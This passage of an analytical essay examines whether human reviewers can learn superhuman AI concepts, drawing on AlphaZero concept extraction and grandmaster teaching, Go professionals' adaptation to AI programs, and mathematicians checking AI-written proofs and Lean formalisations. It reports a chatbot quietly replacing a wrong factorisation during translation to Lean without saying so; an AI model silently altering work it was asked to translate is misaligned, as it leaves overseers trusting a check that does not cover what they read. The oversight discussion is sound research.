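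For any position, the search leaves behind the line AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it rated lower. Each position along a line also produces a long list of numbers, called activations, in every layer of the network. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. Multiplying every activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. If the concept is the reason for the plan, the score should be higher along the preferred line than along the rejected one. So they look for the list of weights, *v*, that solves this problem:

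minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

zₜ⁺ is the activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ is the activations after *t* moves of the rejected one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping it small drives most of the weights to zero, which leaves out activations that don't help to tell the lines apart. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the inequalities as printed, so in practice the method has to require some minimum gap.

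Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values (3, 1, 2) along the preferred line and (1, 1, 3) along the rejected one. A weight of 0.5 on the first activation and zero on the others gives the preferred line a score of 1.5 and the rejected line 0.5. One weight is enough here, so the method would leave the other two at zero. The real layers have up to 16,384 activations, and each position supplies many inequalities, but the problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one.

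When a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality, because the concept should be weaker along the preferred line. They also add rejected lines that branch off a few moves later, which leaves fewer lists of weights that fit by accident. Before looking for new concepts, they checked the method on ones that people had already labelled. The method can still miss any concept that the network stores in a more complicated way than a weighted sum.

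To choose which layers to search, Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent directions that each set of activations spanned. AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions in layer 19 and 6,771 in layer 23, compared with 7,857 and 6,544 for the human games. The two sets hardly differed in the layers between. Schut and colleagues treat the count as a rough proxy for the number of concepts, and they take the gap of 3 to 5% as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain something the human games don't. The raw positions in AlphaZero's games were no more varied than the human ones, which counts against the explanation that stranger positions produced the extra directions.

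### Filtering for ideas that are new and teachable

This procedure produces a large number of candidate concepts, many of them useless. Some are ideas people already know, and others apply only to the position they came from.

Schut and colleagues favoured ideas that AlphaZero learned late by keeping only positions in which two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker.

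Schut and colleagues also tested novelty directly by trying to rebuild each candidate's list of weights from directions found in AlphaZero's games, and again from the same number of directions found in human games. A candidate passed if AlphaZero's directions gave the more accurate copy at every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the candidates that had survived the teachability filter described below. It is a reasonable test of whether an idea shows up in human games, though a player may know an idea and never get to use it. They admit that novelty in chess is partly subjective, because almost any new idea resembles some older, more general one.

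The researchers tested whether each candidate concept could be taught by using another AI as the pupil. For each candidate, they found example positions, called prototypes, in which the same list of weights separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. As the pupil, they picked the latest version saved earlier in AlphaZero's training that chose the same best move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the examples. This version had learned chess but apparently not the concept. They trained it to copy the finished program's choices on some of the examples, then tested it on the rest.

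After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the pupils did as well on the concept as versions of AlphaZero that had trained through 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play. The same pupils improved much less when Schut and colleagues trained them on random positions from AlphaZero's games. So a teacher who picks the right examples can save a neural network a great deal of practice, as the album of rare chicks might do for a chick sexer. Training on the concept examples also made the pupils better at random positions, so some of what they learned was general.

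The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. About 24 of every 1,000 survived it, and 17 or 18 survived both stages. Schut and colleagues link the high removal rate to their rule for choosing a pupil. Some of the removed concepts may have been too easy rather than too hard, because even weak versions of the program had already learned them. Every concept that reached the grandmasters had passed a test of whether it could be taught through examples.

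An AI pupil is also an imperfect stand-in for a person. The pupil was an earlier version of its teacher, with the same network design and the same board encoding. It might easily learn concepts that no human could and, being only half-trained, might fail to learn others that a grandmaster could grasp.

### Three phases with four grandmasters

The four players ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players, and all had held world championship titles of some kind. The journal version does not name them, but *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess blogger's review of the preprint, lists them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

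Three of the players received three concepts each and the fourth received four. Schut and colleagues gave each player a different set so they could try as many concepts as possible. In the first phase, each player chose a move in four puzzles for each concept. In the second, the player saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's solution and the main variations. In the third, the player tried four new puzzles for each concept. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

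Schut and colleagues didn't explain the concepts in words or tell the players which puzzles belonged together, so the players had to notice for themselves that four of the 12 or 16 positions shared an idea. The researchers chose this method because chess players already train on themed puzzles, and because it avoided the risk of a bad explanation. Players might have learned more if they had known the grouping.

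| Grandmaster | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gives the fourth player's score on the second test as 44% (seven out of 16). The journal version gives seven out of 15 but still reports a six-point gain, which fits the preprint's figure. The one-puzzle difference hardly changes the total.

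### How sure the gain is

The players' combined score rose by 22 percentage points. If all 103 answers were independent, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about 4 to 40 points. With 24 correct out of 52, it would be 3 to 39. Even on this most generous assumption, the data fit anything from a small improvement to a very large one.

The answers were not independent, because they came from only four people and covered only 13 concepts. A player who grasps an idea may solve several of its puzzles, and one who is tired or short of time may do badly on all 12. Treating each concept as one observation is safer. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If teaching had no effect and scores were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time.

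Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. The 13 changes are whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight above zero and two below it, so their standard error must be at least 0.32. At 0.32, the confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.5 extra puzzles out of four, or 4 to 38 percentage points. The gain would still be significant only if the changes varied about as little as possible.

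The overall gain also depends heavily on the first grandmaster, who solved nothing at first and then five out of 12. Without that player, the others went from 33% to 49%, and the interval for their gain includes zero. The player with the worst first score improved most and the one with the best improved least, as one would expect if some of the first scores were unlucky. But all four improved, and the gains are about as large as one could hope to detect with four people. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger study.

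### A concept that one player partly learned

After being taught one concept, a grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. In one of these puzzles, the grandmaster played a bishop to e3, a natural developing move that helps to control the centre. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop further along the same diagonal, to g5, where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then goes back to e3. Black seems to have gained a free move, but the pawn's advance has weakened the squares around Black's king.

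The weakness matters a few moves later, when White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Players usually value a queen at nine points and the other two pieces at six together, so this is normally a bad trade. Here White stands better after it because Black's pawn is on h6, and would be losing if the pawn were still on its original square.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to d2. Five moves later it pushes the pawn in front of its king and sacrifices it to open the position. The grandmaster missed this too, but afterwards explained why the queen move was useful and said the pawn push "is not natural".

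It's hard to say what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that both plans exploit the opponent's weaknesses for long-term gain, often by improving the placement of pieces, but they warn that this description may not capture the concept. They also compared it with concepts that people have already named, and found links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. These descriptions may help a grandmaster a little, but nobody could learn the concept from them, and the grandmasters learned it from example positions instead.

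That would be a problem for a reviewer who has to explain a decision to others or teach the idea to a colleague. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, by Press and Golubev (2026), addresses it with a method called BinProp. It compares the continuation after a strong move with the continuation after a weaker one and looks for properties that appear in only one of them. This is similar to the contrast between preferred and rejected lines, except that the result is a description in English. Press and Golubev score each description by how well its idea carries over to new positions, which is a much stricter test than whether an explanation sounds good. When they asked leading language models to explain moves, the models did surprisingly badly and mostly described surface features of the board. BinProp nearly tripled the average score. However, an idea that carries over to new positions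 may still be hard for a person to learn.

### Finding the move and then rejecting it

The preprint also describes a concept that a grandmaster did not learn. A wrong answer didn't always mean that a player had missed the idea. In their written notes on the puzzles, grandmasters sometimes named AlphaZero's move as a possibility but chose another. Schut and colleagues list overthinking among the factors that may have affected the scores.

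The scoring doesn't distinguish a player who considered the right move and rejected it from one who never saw it, though they need different help. A player who considered the move already knows the patterns that suggest it and needs help judging where it leads.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* makes a similar point about the bishop puzzle. It argues that people often know a concept and spot it on the board, but miss one critical move in the variations that follow. Weighing several ideas against each other can also be harder than finding them. On this view, grandmasters fall short of AlphaZero mainly because they can't calculate as well, and four solved examples won't improve their calculation.

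This is a reasonable objection to the claim that AlphaZero has concepts people lack. Schut and colleagues accept that provoking a weakness is an old idea, and they think AlphaZero differs mostly in when and how it applies such ideas. The objection doesn't explain the players' improvement as well, since an hour with the solutions can't have made them better at calculating. They may have learned which lines were worth calculating, which is a large part of what chess patterns are for. Or they may have learned only to distrust the obvious move.

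If calculation is the main obstacle, a reviewer may not need the concept, because an AI can show the critical line and a strong player can follow it move by move. That works when the line ends in an obvious result, such as checkmate. But the queen sacrifice leads to a position where White has less material and better long-term chances, and a player without the concept may misjudge that position.

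Someone reviewing an AI's plan is in much the same situation as a grandmaster who names AlphaZero's move and rejects it. The reviewer has to judge the plan but doesn't have to invent it. Approving a bad plan is more dangerous than rejecting a good one, but the experiment could not measure that mistake because AlphaZero's move was the right answer to every puzzle. A player who had only learned to pick the strangest sensible move would have scored well. A test for reviewers would need to include positions that look like examples of the concept but where the concept's typical move loses.

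### What the experiment leaves out

The grandmaster experiment had no control group, although the researchers had compared the AI pupils with others that trained on random positions. A second group could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games before taking the same final test. Or the players could have tried puzzles from concepts they had not studied, to see whether their scores rose on those too. Because the AI pupils got better at random positions, I expect at least some of the human gain to be general.

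Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have primed players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves, but they say that top players do this all the time and so are probably less susceptible. That reply is only partly convincing, because even a world champion doesn't normally know that the obvious move is likely to be wrong, and 12 solved puzzles from this set would teach them that.

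Puzzle difficulty could also have affected the scores. Random allocation means neither test was harder by design, but each test had four puzzles per concept, so one unusually easy puzzle can change a concept's score by 25 percentage points. Giving half the players the two sets in the opposite order would have helped if there had been enough players and they had shared the same concepts.

Nobody tested the players again weeks later or checked whether they used the ideas in their own games. A rise in rating would be hard to detect, because a handful of concepts would rarely come up and these players are already near the top of the scale. The players may also have forgotten the ideas quickly, since they had no particular reason to meet these positions again soon.

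### How long the teaching took

The experiment wasn't designed to measure teaching time, but the preprint gives some idea of it. Schut and colleagues asked players to spend about two hours on the first test, one hour on AlphaZero's solutions and two hours on the second test. The players worked at home, so the true times may have been different. At the requested pace, a player with three concepts would have spent about an hour learning each one, with 40 minutes on the puzzles and 20 on their solutions. The player with four concepts would have spent about 45 minutes on each.

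We can roughly compare this gain with the records from tutoring software. The grandmasters' improvement from 25% to 47% is a gain of about one on the log-odds scale, or 0.25 for each of the four examples. The typical student gained 0.09 per attempt. At that rate, the grandmasters would have reached only 32%. So they may have learned two or three times as much from each example as a student does from a practice question, though the margin of error is wide enough that they may have learned no more. Each example also took a grandmaster 11 to 15 minutes, far longer than most steps in an algebra problem.

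If the players had kept improving at the same rate, they would have needed about six more examples per concept to reach 80%, for a total of two to two and a half hours. This is a guess, since nobody went beyond four examples and the rate itself is uncertain. Schut and colleagues think unlimited time might lead to deeper insights. They would also like to let players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, which would be a first step towards the conversational tutoring that Kim and colleagues propose.

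The experiment supports the claim that a world-class expert can get better at using a pre-selected concept after seeing about four examples of it. Schut and colleagues chose such strong players because they suspected that only people at the edge of human knowledge could learn ideas beyond it. A strong club player, who knows fewer patterns, would probably have understood much less of the same solutions. Schut and colleagues say that other learners may need a different kind of teaching.

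A laboratory could apply the same filter on purpose and let its AI act only on concepts that its reviewers can learn, which would keep the amount they have to study manageable. But if only one candidate in 40 passed, as happened here, the laboratory would give up most of the concepts its AI had found without knowing their value.

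## How quickly Go professionals took up the ideas of AI programs

The four grandmasters spent about an hour on solutions that researchers had picked for them. Professional Go players have had several years to learn from superhuman programs, and they chose for themselves what to study. Their recorded games show roughly when their play changed.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In the second game it played a move called a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, although players learn from an early age to make such moves only on the third or fourth. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) mentions AlphaGo's estimate that a human would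 choose the move one time in 10,000. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. He says the idea is now part of ordinary Go knowledge.

### Watching a program and questioning it

Professionals got access to superhuman play in stages:

| Date | What became available | What a player could see |
|---|---|---|
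| March 2016 | AlphaGo's five games against Lee Sedol | The moves |
| May 2017 | 50 games that AlphaGo played against itself | The moves |
| October 2017 | Leela Zero, a free program | The program's choice in any position |
| Soon afterwards | Study tools such as Lizzie | Several candidate moves, the likely replies and the winning chances after each |

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used Leela Zero to evaluate 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move, they measured how far the player's chance of winning fell below what the program's choice would have given. If the program's move leaves a player with a 52% chance and the player's own move leaves 49%, the loss is three percentage points. The average loss was 3.5 points.

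A program can only measure how far a move falls short according to the program's own evaluation, but the measure seems to track real strength. In the first 150 moves, winners gave up 3.43 points a move and losers 3.88. In 2020 a 13-year-old professional confessed to using a program during an online match. She had given up 1.02 points a move in the opening of that match, compared with 2.35 in her other 51 professional games.

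The professionals' moves hardly improved in the 19 months between the match in Seoul and the release of Leela Zero. After the release they improved markedly, almost entirely in the first 50 moves of the game. Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from seeing an AI's reasoning but learn little from seeing only its moves.

That may be right, but the players also had more material to learn from. Before October 2017 they had perhaps a hundred AlphaGo games to study. Afterwards they could ask a program about any position, including one from a game they had lost the day before, and see how it would answer their own ideas. The programs gave no reasons in words. They mostly provided as many examples as the players wanted, with immediate feedback, which is close to what the students in the tutoring records had.

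Shin and colleagues used players in military service as a comparison group. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29, and a serving player has little study time, no powerful computer and at most one tournament a month. Players who were serving when the programs came out did not improve. After the free programs arrived, the other players' average loss per move fell by 0.28 points more than that of the serving players (standard error 0.09). Players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, had not fallen behind in the same way, so service alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

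The comparison is weaker evidence that players learned more from the free programs than from AlphaGo's published games. In the 19 months before Leela Zero, the corresponding estimate was 0.08, with a standard error of 0.13. The difference between 0.28 and 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.16 if the two estimates are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. The serving players also missed the conversations in which other professionals passed on what they had found, so the 0.28 points combine learning from a program with learning from people who had one.

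Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, describe another analysis by Choi and colleagues that tracked the gain for longer. Move quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year of the first free program's release, and levelled off at a gain of about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. Choi and colleagues date the free program to early 2017, most of a year before Leela Zero's release, so the starting date is uncertain by several months.

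Nobody recorded how many hours the players studied with the programs. Two years at four hours a day comes to about 2,900 hours, and most must have spent less than that, since they also had tournaments to play. The players had already spent years learning to recognize patterns in Go.

### How much of the gain was copying

A player who memorises a program's moves will score well without understanding them. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), two of the same researchers and two new colleagues examined whether memorising explained the gain. They used a stronger database, with 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, and a different program, KataGo. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, and compared each player with his or her own earlier play so that a change in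 who was playing would not count as learning.

The quality of professionals' decisions was nearly flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. For every game, Shin and colleagues also identified the first move that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. That move tends to come later as the database grows, because more sequences have already been played, but it suddenly came earlier after the AI programs appeared.

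New moves also improved. Before the AI programs, they were about 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, ordinary moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, which nearly closed the gap. Shin and colleagues say the novelty may have caused some of the improvement, but they don't claim to have shown it.

They ran several tests of the memorising explanation:

- About 40% of the players' moves matched KataGo's first choice. The other 60% improved too.
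- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. Quality still rose between moves 21 and 50.
- When an opponent departed from the program's preferred line, so that a memorised sequence would run out, players' replies were also better than before.
- Adding 600,000 moves from games between programs to the archive, dated just before the programs' arrival, hardly changed the rise in novelty.

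These tests rule out copying a whole game from memory, but they are less convincing about shorter sequences. Go players learn standard sequences for the corners of the board, called joseki. Silver describes how AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, rediscovered the human joseki and then dropped some in favour of its own. Top players studied the new sequences until they became the norm. A player who has memorised one can use it at move 25 in a position nobody has seen before. Programs also often rate several moves almost equally, so a player who remembered and played the second choice would count as disagreeing with the program.

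Storing patterns like these is a normal part of becoming an expert, as it is in chess. The Go players' improved replies to unexpected moves are the best sign that they had also learned something more general.

### Openings changed quickly and then settled

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analyzed 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024. His main measure covers only the first two moves. If rotations and mirror images count as the same, players have used 256 different opening pairs, and eight of those account for 90% of the games.

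Beheim measured how much the popularity of these openings changed from one year to the next. The measure is zero when the two years are identical and grows as they differ. It spiked in 2018, the first full year after Leela Zero's release, and in the most recent years it has returned to its level before AlphaGo. The measure can return to that level without players going back to their old openings. If the share of games that begin a certain way falls from 60% to 30% in one year and then stays there, the measure jumps once and drops back to zero.

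Beheim calls the disruption modest and short-lived. Players in the early 1930s experimented far more, and many long-standing openings died out after the Second World War. The programs brought no new family of openings. Shin and colleagues found a sharp rise in novelty, but they followed whole sequences for up to 60 moves. A new way of playing out a corner would raise their measure and might leave the first two moves unchanged. Beheim did find a similar brief spike in moves three to five.

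His explanation is that people and programs had already converged, since programs that taught themselves without human games arrived at many openings that professionals were already playing. He suggests that AlphaGo's style would have been revolutionary to players in 1916 but not necessarily in 2016. If so, professionals took up the programs' openings quickly partly because they had less to learn than they feared. If an AI's concepts were further from human ones, people might take much longer to learn them.

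### The middle game has been slower

Most of a Go game comes after the opening, when players fight for territory and a move in one corner can decide a battle elsewhere. Professionals' moves fall furthest short of the best available moves in this phase, and the 2020 study by Shin and colleagues found no improvement between moves 51 and 140. Their data end in March 2020, 29 months after the release of Leela Zero. The researchers suggest that middle-game positions may be too complex and vary too much between games for players to find general principles.

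Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured tension, their term for how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. They used KataGo, which estimates which player will end up owning each point. They added a stone at a random empty point and checked how those estimates changed. Two groups, or a group and a contested area, have a strong link if their prospects tend to shift together. Links also weaken with distance.

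Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, and it grows when many parts of the board depend on one another. If three areas are unsettled and every pair has a link of strength 1, the tension is 2. Removing one link lowers it to about 1.4, and removing a second lowers it to 1. Cerioli and colleagues added up the average tension over the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026.

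Total tension in professional games, meaning how much of the board is left unresolved, was fairly steady until 2007. It began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before the rise. Professionals now leave more of the board unresolved, as strong programs do. Better play alone doesn't explain the change, because tension falls as amateurs improve. Beginners' games have more tension than those of a program that plays at random, since beginners pick fights everywhere and leave weak groups behind.

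The dates only loosely fit the idea that professionals learned from AI. The rise began about eight years before AlphaGo, when programs were far too weak to teach professionals much. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the rise coincided with early advances in computer Go. Online play and larger databases seem at least as likely to have started it, and Beheim finds that openings were already changing faster in the internet era. Cerioli and colleagues also group the games into four-year periods of about 150 games each. The period with the peak runs from nearly two years before Leela Zero's release to a little over two years after it, so their figures can't show whether professionals took six months or three years to change.

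Professionals who play more complicated positions don't necessarily play them well. Cerioli and colleagues counted mistakes that cost more than three points on the final score in 200 recent professional games, looking only at positions where either side could still win. Professionals made almost none in the first 40 moves, but they made them on about 5 to 10% of moves between 80 and 150 and on nearly 15% between 170 and 190. Programs from computer tournaments averaged 2.1% over the whole game, less than half the professionals' rate, and stayed low throughout.

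Some of the rise may come from tiredness and time pressure, which a reviewer working without a clock could avoid. KataGo, which judged the mistakes, may also favour programs built like itself. Cerioli and colleagues give no error rates for games before 2016, so despite their title they haven't shown that professionals handle complex positions better than they used to. The 2020 study compared the two periods and found no gain in the middle game.

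### Why reviewers should expect to be slower

Go professionals learn under unusually good conditions. Studying the game is their job, and better play can win them more prize money. From late 2017 they could use free programs that evaluated any move within seconds, at any time of day. The rules barely change over decades, so a corner sequence learned in 2018 can still be worth knowing years later. By contrast, someone who reviews AI-written software or biology experiments usually has other work to do, and may find that the next AI system relies on different ideas.

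Go players can also find out whether a program's advice was right, because if it recommends a bad move, some opponent will eventually beat the players who adopt it. Cerioli and colleagues mention that certain arrangements of stones can systematically mislead such programs. Professionals who trained only on a program's scores could pick up the same blind spots, but they would have a chance of discovering them in tournaments. Few plans that need a reviewer can be tested this safely.

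Even with these advantages, the professionals remain far behind the programs. Beheim notes that no human player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. For a gap that size, the rating formula predicts about one human win in 1,600 games. None of these researchers tested whether, after years of study, Go professionals can recognise a superhuman program's bad moves.

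## Mathematicians checking proofs built on unfamiliar ideas

Mathematicians often have to judge work they could not have produced. When someone posts a long proof, other experts have to find a mistake or accept the result, and sometimes the main ideas are new to all of them. They work under better conditions than most reviewers of AI plans will have, because they can take years, they agree on what counts as a valid step, and a wrong proof does little damage while they check it.

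### One proof absorbed, one still disputed

Between November 2002 and July 2003, the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman posted three papers online, about 70 pages in all, claiming to settle the Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture, which dates from 1904, is roughly that a finite three-dimensional space without edges must be a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Perelman left out so many details that experts couldn't tell at first whether the argument was complete. Several teams went through it line by line, filled every gap they found, and by 2006 had written full accounts of hundreds of pages each.

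Perelman's ideas were new, but geometers already had most of the knowledge they needed to follow them. Richard Hamilton had spent two decades developing Ricci flow, a process that evens out the curvature of a space much as heat spreads through a metal bar, and specialists knew exactly where his approach had got stuck. Perelman's early results dealt with that obstacle. Readers could check them one at a time and use them on other problems before anyone had judged the whole proof. He also lectured on the proof and answered questions in the United States in spring 2003.

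In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, about 500 pages in total, that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns the prime factors of whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *a* + *b* = *c*. The proof relied on a theory he had developed largely alone and on much of his earlier work. Readers had to learn a large new vocabulary before they reached anything they could test, and little of what they learned along the way helped with their own research. Mochizuki rarely travelled to explain the theory.

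Two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent a week in Kyoto in March 2018 discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They then wrote that one step had a gap that no small change could repair. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory by simplifying away distinctions that mattered. His institute's journal published the papers in 2021, but this changed few minds.

The two cases fit the difference between adding one idea to a pattern library and building a new library. Perelman's readers needed a few new tools in a field they knew, while Mochizuki asked number theorists to learn a new field first. Another explanation is that Perelman was right and Mochizuki may not be. If Mochizuki's proof really has the gap that Scholze and Stix describe, more study would never have led number theorists to accept it. Two cases can't show which explanation is correct, and the people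 involved couldn't easily tell either. An expert who is stuck on a proof may lack a concept or may be looking at a mistake, and the two can feel much the same. It took nearly six years for two outside experts to set out a precise objection to Mochizuki's proof, and he still says they lacked the concept.

Even accepted proofs depend partly on trust. In Vice's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said he believed that no human, alive or dead, knew every detail of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A new proof may cite 20 others, including one of 1,000 pages that readers accept because a respected senior mathematician uses it. Buzzard thought there was a small chance that something important was wrong. Relying on senior mathematicians works when they have understood the parts they vouch for.

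### Letting a computer check the steps

In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use to stack oranges. Part of the proof consisted of large computer calculations. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts that twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and then said they were 99% certain it was correct. There was too much for them to check by hand, although they had the concepts they needed.

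Hales decided to have a computer check every logical step to remove the last 1% of doubt. He announced the project, called Flyspeck, in January 2003 and finished it in August 2014. It took more than eleven years, nearly three times as long as the refereeing.

Scholze, who had found the gap in Mochizuki's proof, soon had doubts about one of his own. He and Dustin Clausen were developing a new foundation for part of mathematics, and a central theorem depended on an argument so complicated that he could barely hold it in his head. "It's some very convoluted thing with many moving parts," he told Quanta Magazine (2021). He wrote the proof down in November 2019, and a year later he asked Buzzard whether it could be checked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify a proof.

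Volunteers took up the challenge, which became known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment. They confirmed the part that worried Scholze most within about six months and finished the whole theorem in July 2022. So even the author of a new concept may be unable to vouch for an argument that uses it, though a computer can check the argument without any knowledge of the subject.

The machine can do this because its job is narrow. A large part of Lean translates what people type into a long series of elementary steps. A much smaller part, the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier steps under fixed rules. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor who doesn't need to know the business to see whether the accounts add up.

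The volunteers, however, had to understand Scholze's argument well enough to write it in Lean. Their project produced both a machine-checked proof and a group of people who knew that proof in detail. When an AI writes the Lean code, nobody has to learn the proof, so mathematicians can now be sure that a theorem is true long before any of them understands why.

### 722 manuscripts in a day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not made public. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the results into 372 families, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. By 9 October, OpenAI had put 300 of the main results, about 42%, into Lean, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). The Economist, quoted in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026),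 counted only 127 papers with Lean code. By either count, most of the manuscripts had no machine-checked proof.

People found errors quickly in some of the others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen more. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the three came from a group without Lean proofs. Finding one bad sign is enough to reject a proof and takes much less time than understanding all of it, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the proof is right. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious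 ones.

Henry Wilton gave perhaps the most useful estimate of how long it would take to read the proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses, he named three solved problems that he cared about a lot and said there were at least ten more. He expected to need months to check and digest the proofs. If he needed six months for 13 problems, each would take two weeks for an expert who already knows the problem and why it matters. At that rate, one person would need about 14 years to get through the 372 families, though nobody is an expert in all of them. Wilton had not yet looked at any of the proofs in detail, so his estimate may be far off.

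Roman Sauer, another contributor to that collection, had a much easier time with two of the results. His favourite trick, which he had used in a paper with a colleague, replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He found both that paper and a later extension of it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. The application amazed him, but he could see within a day or so what the model had done because the concept was his own. Some of the AI's work therefore applies familiar ideas in unexpected places, and a reviewer who knows those ideas has much less to learn.

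But Infobae reports that a colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

Bad writing is a less serious obstacle than a missing concept, because an AI can presumably learn to write better. Mathematicians had made the same complaint about the proof OpenAI announced in September for the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said of the 166-page manuscript that "the paper is not written for humans".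 He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. James Maynard of Oxford found it very hard to gain any understanding from it, although mathematicians believed the proof was correct.

Two months later, mathematicians were still struggling with the AI's papers. They met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes many of them as critical of how the laboratories were handling their results. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous problem. The company withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it. The five said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it, so nobody else can check it until then.

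### The checked proof and the written one

A mathematician who wants to understand a formalised result usually reads the paper and takes the Lean code as a guarantee that the paper is sound. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the guarantee may not cover the paper at all.

Their simplest example is the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a proof that wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. At *x* = 0 the original expression equals 1, but this factorisation equals −1. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without pointing out the change, and returned a proof that Lean accepted. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original proof was correct.

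Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of another function than the result has. The closest Lean theorem needs five, which makes it weaker, and its proof sums a different series. In another place, the paper and the code give different bounds and prove them by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean code doesn't show the paper to be right, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

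Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the code contains a valid solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the theorem is probably correct, but the paper could mislead anyone trying to learn from it. A reviewer who studied the written argument for two weeks might learn a mistake that the certificate had seemed to rule out.

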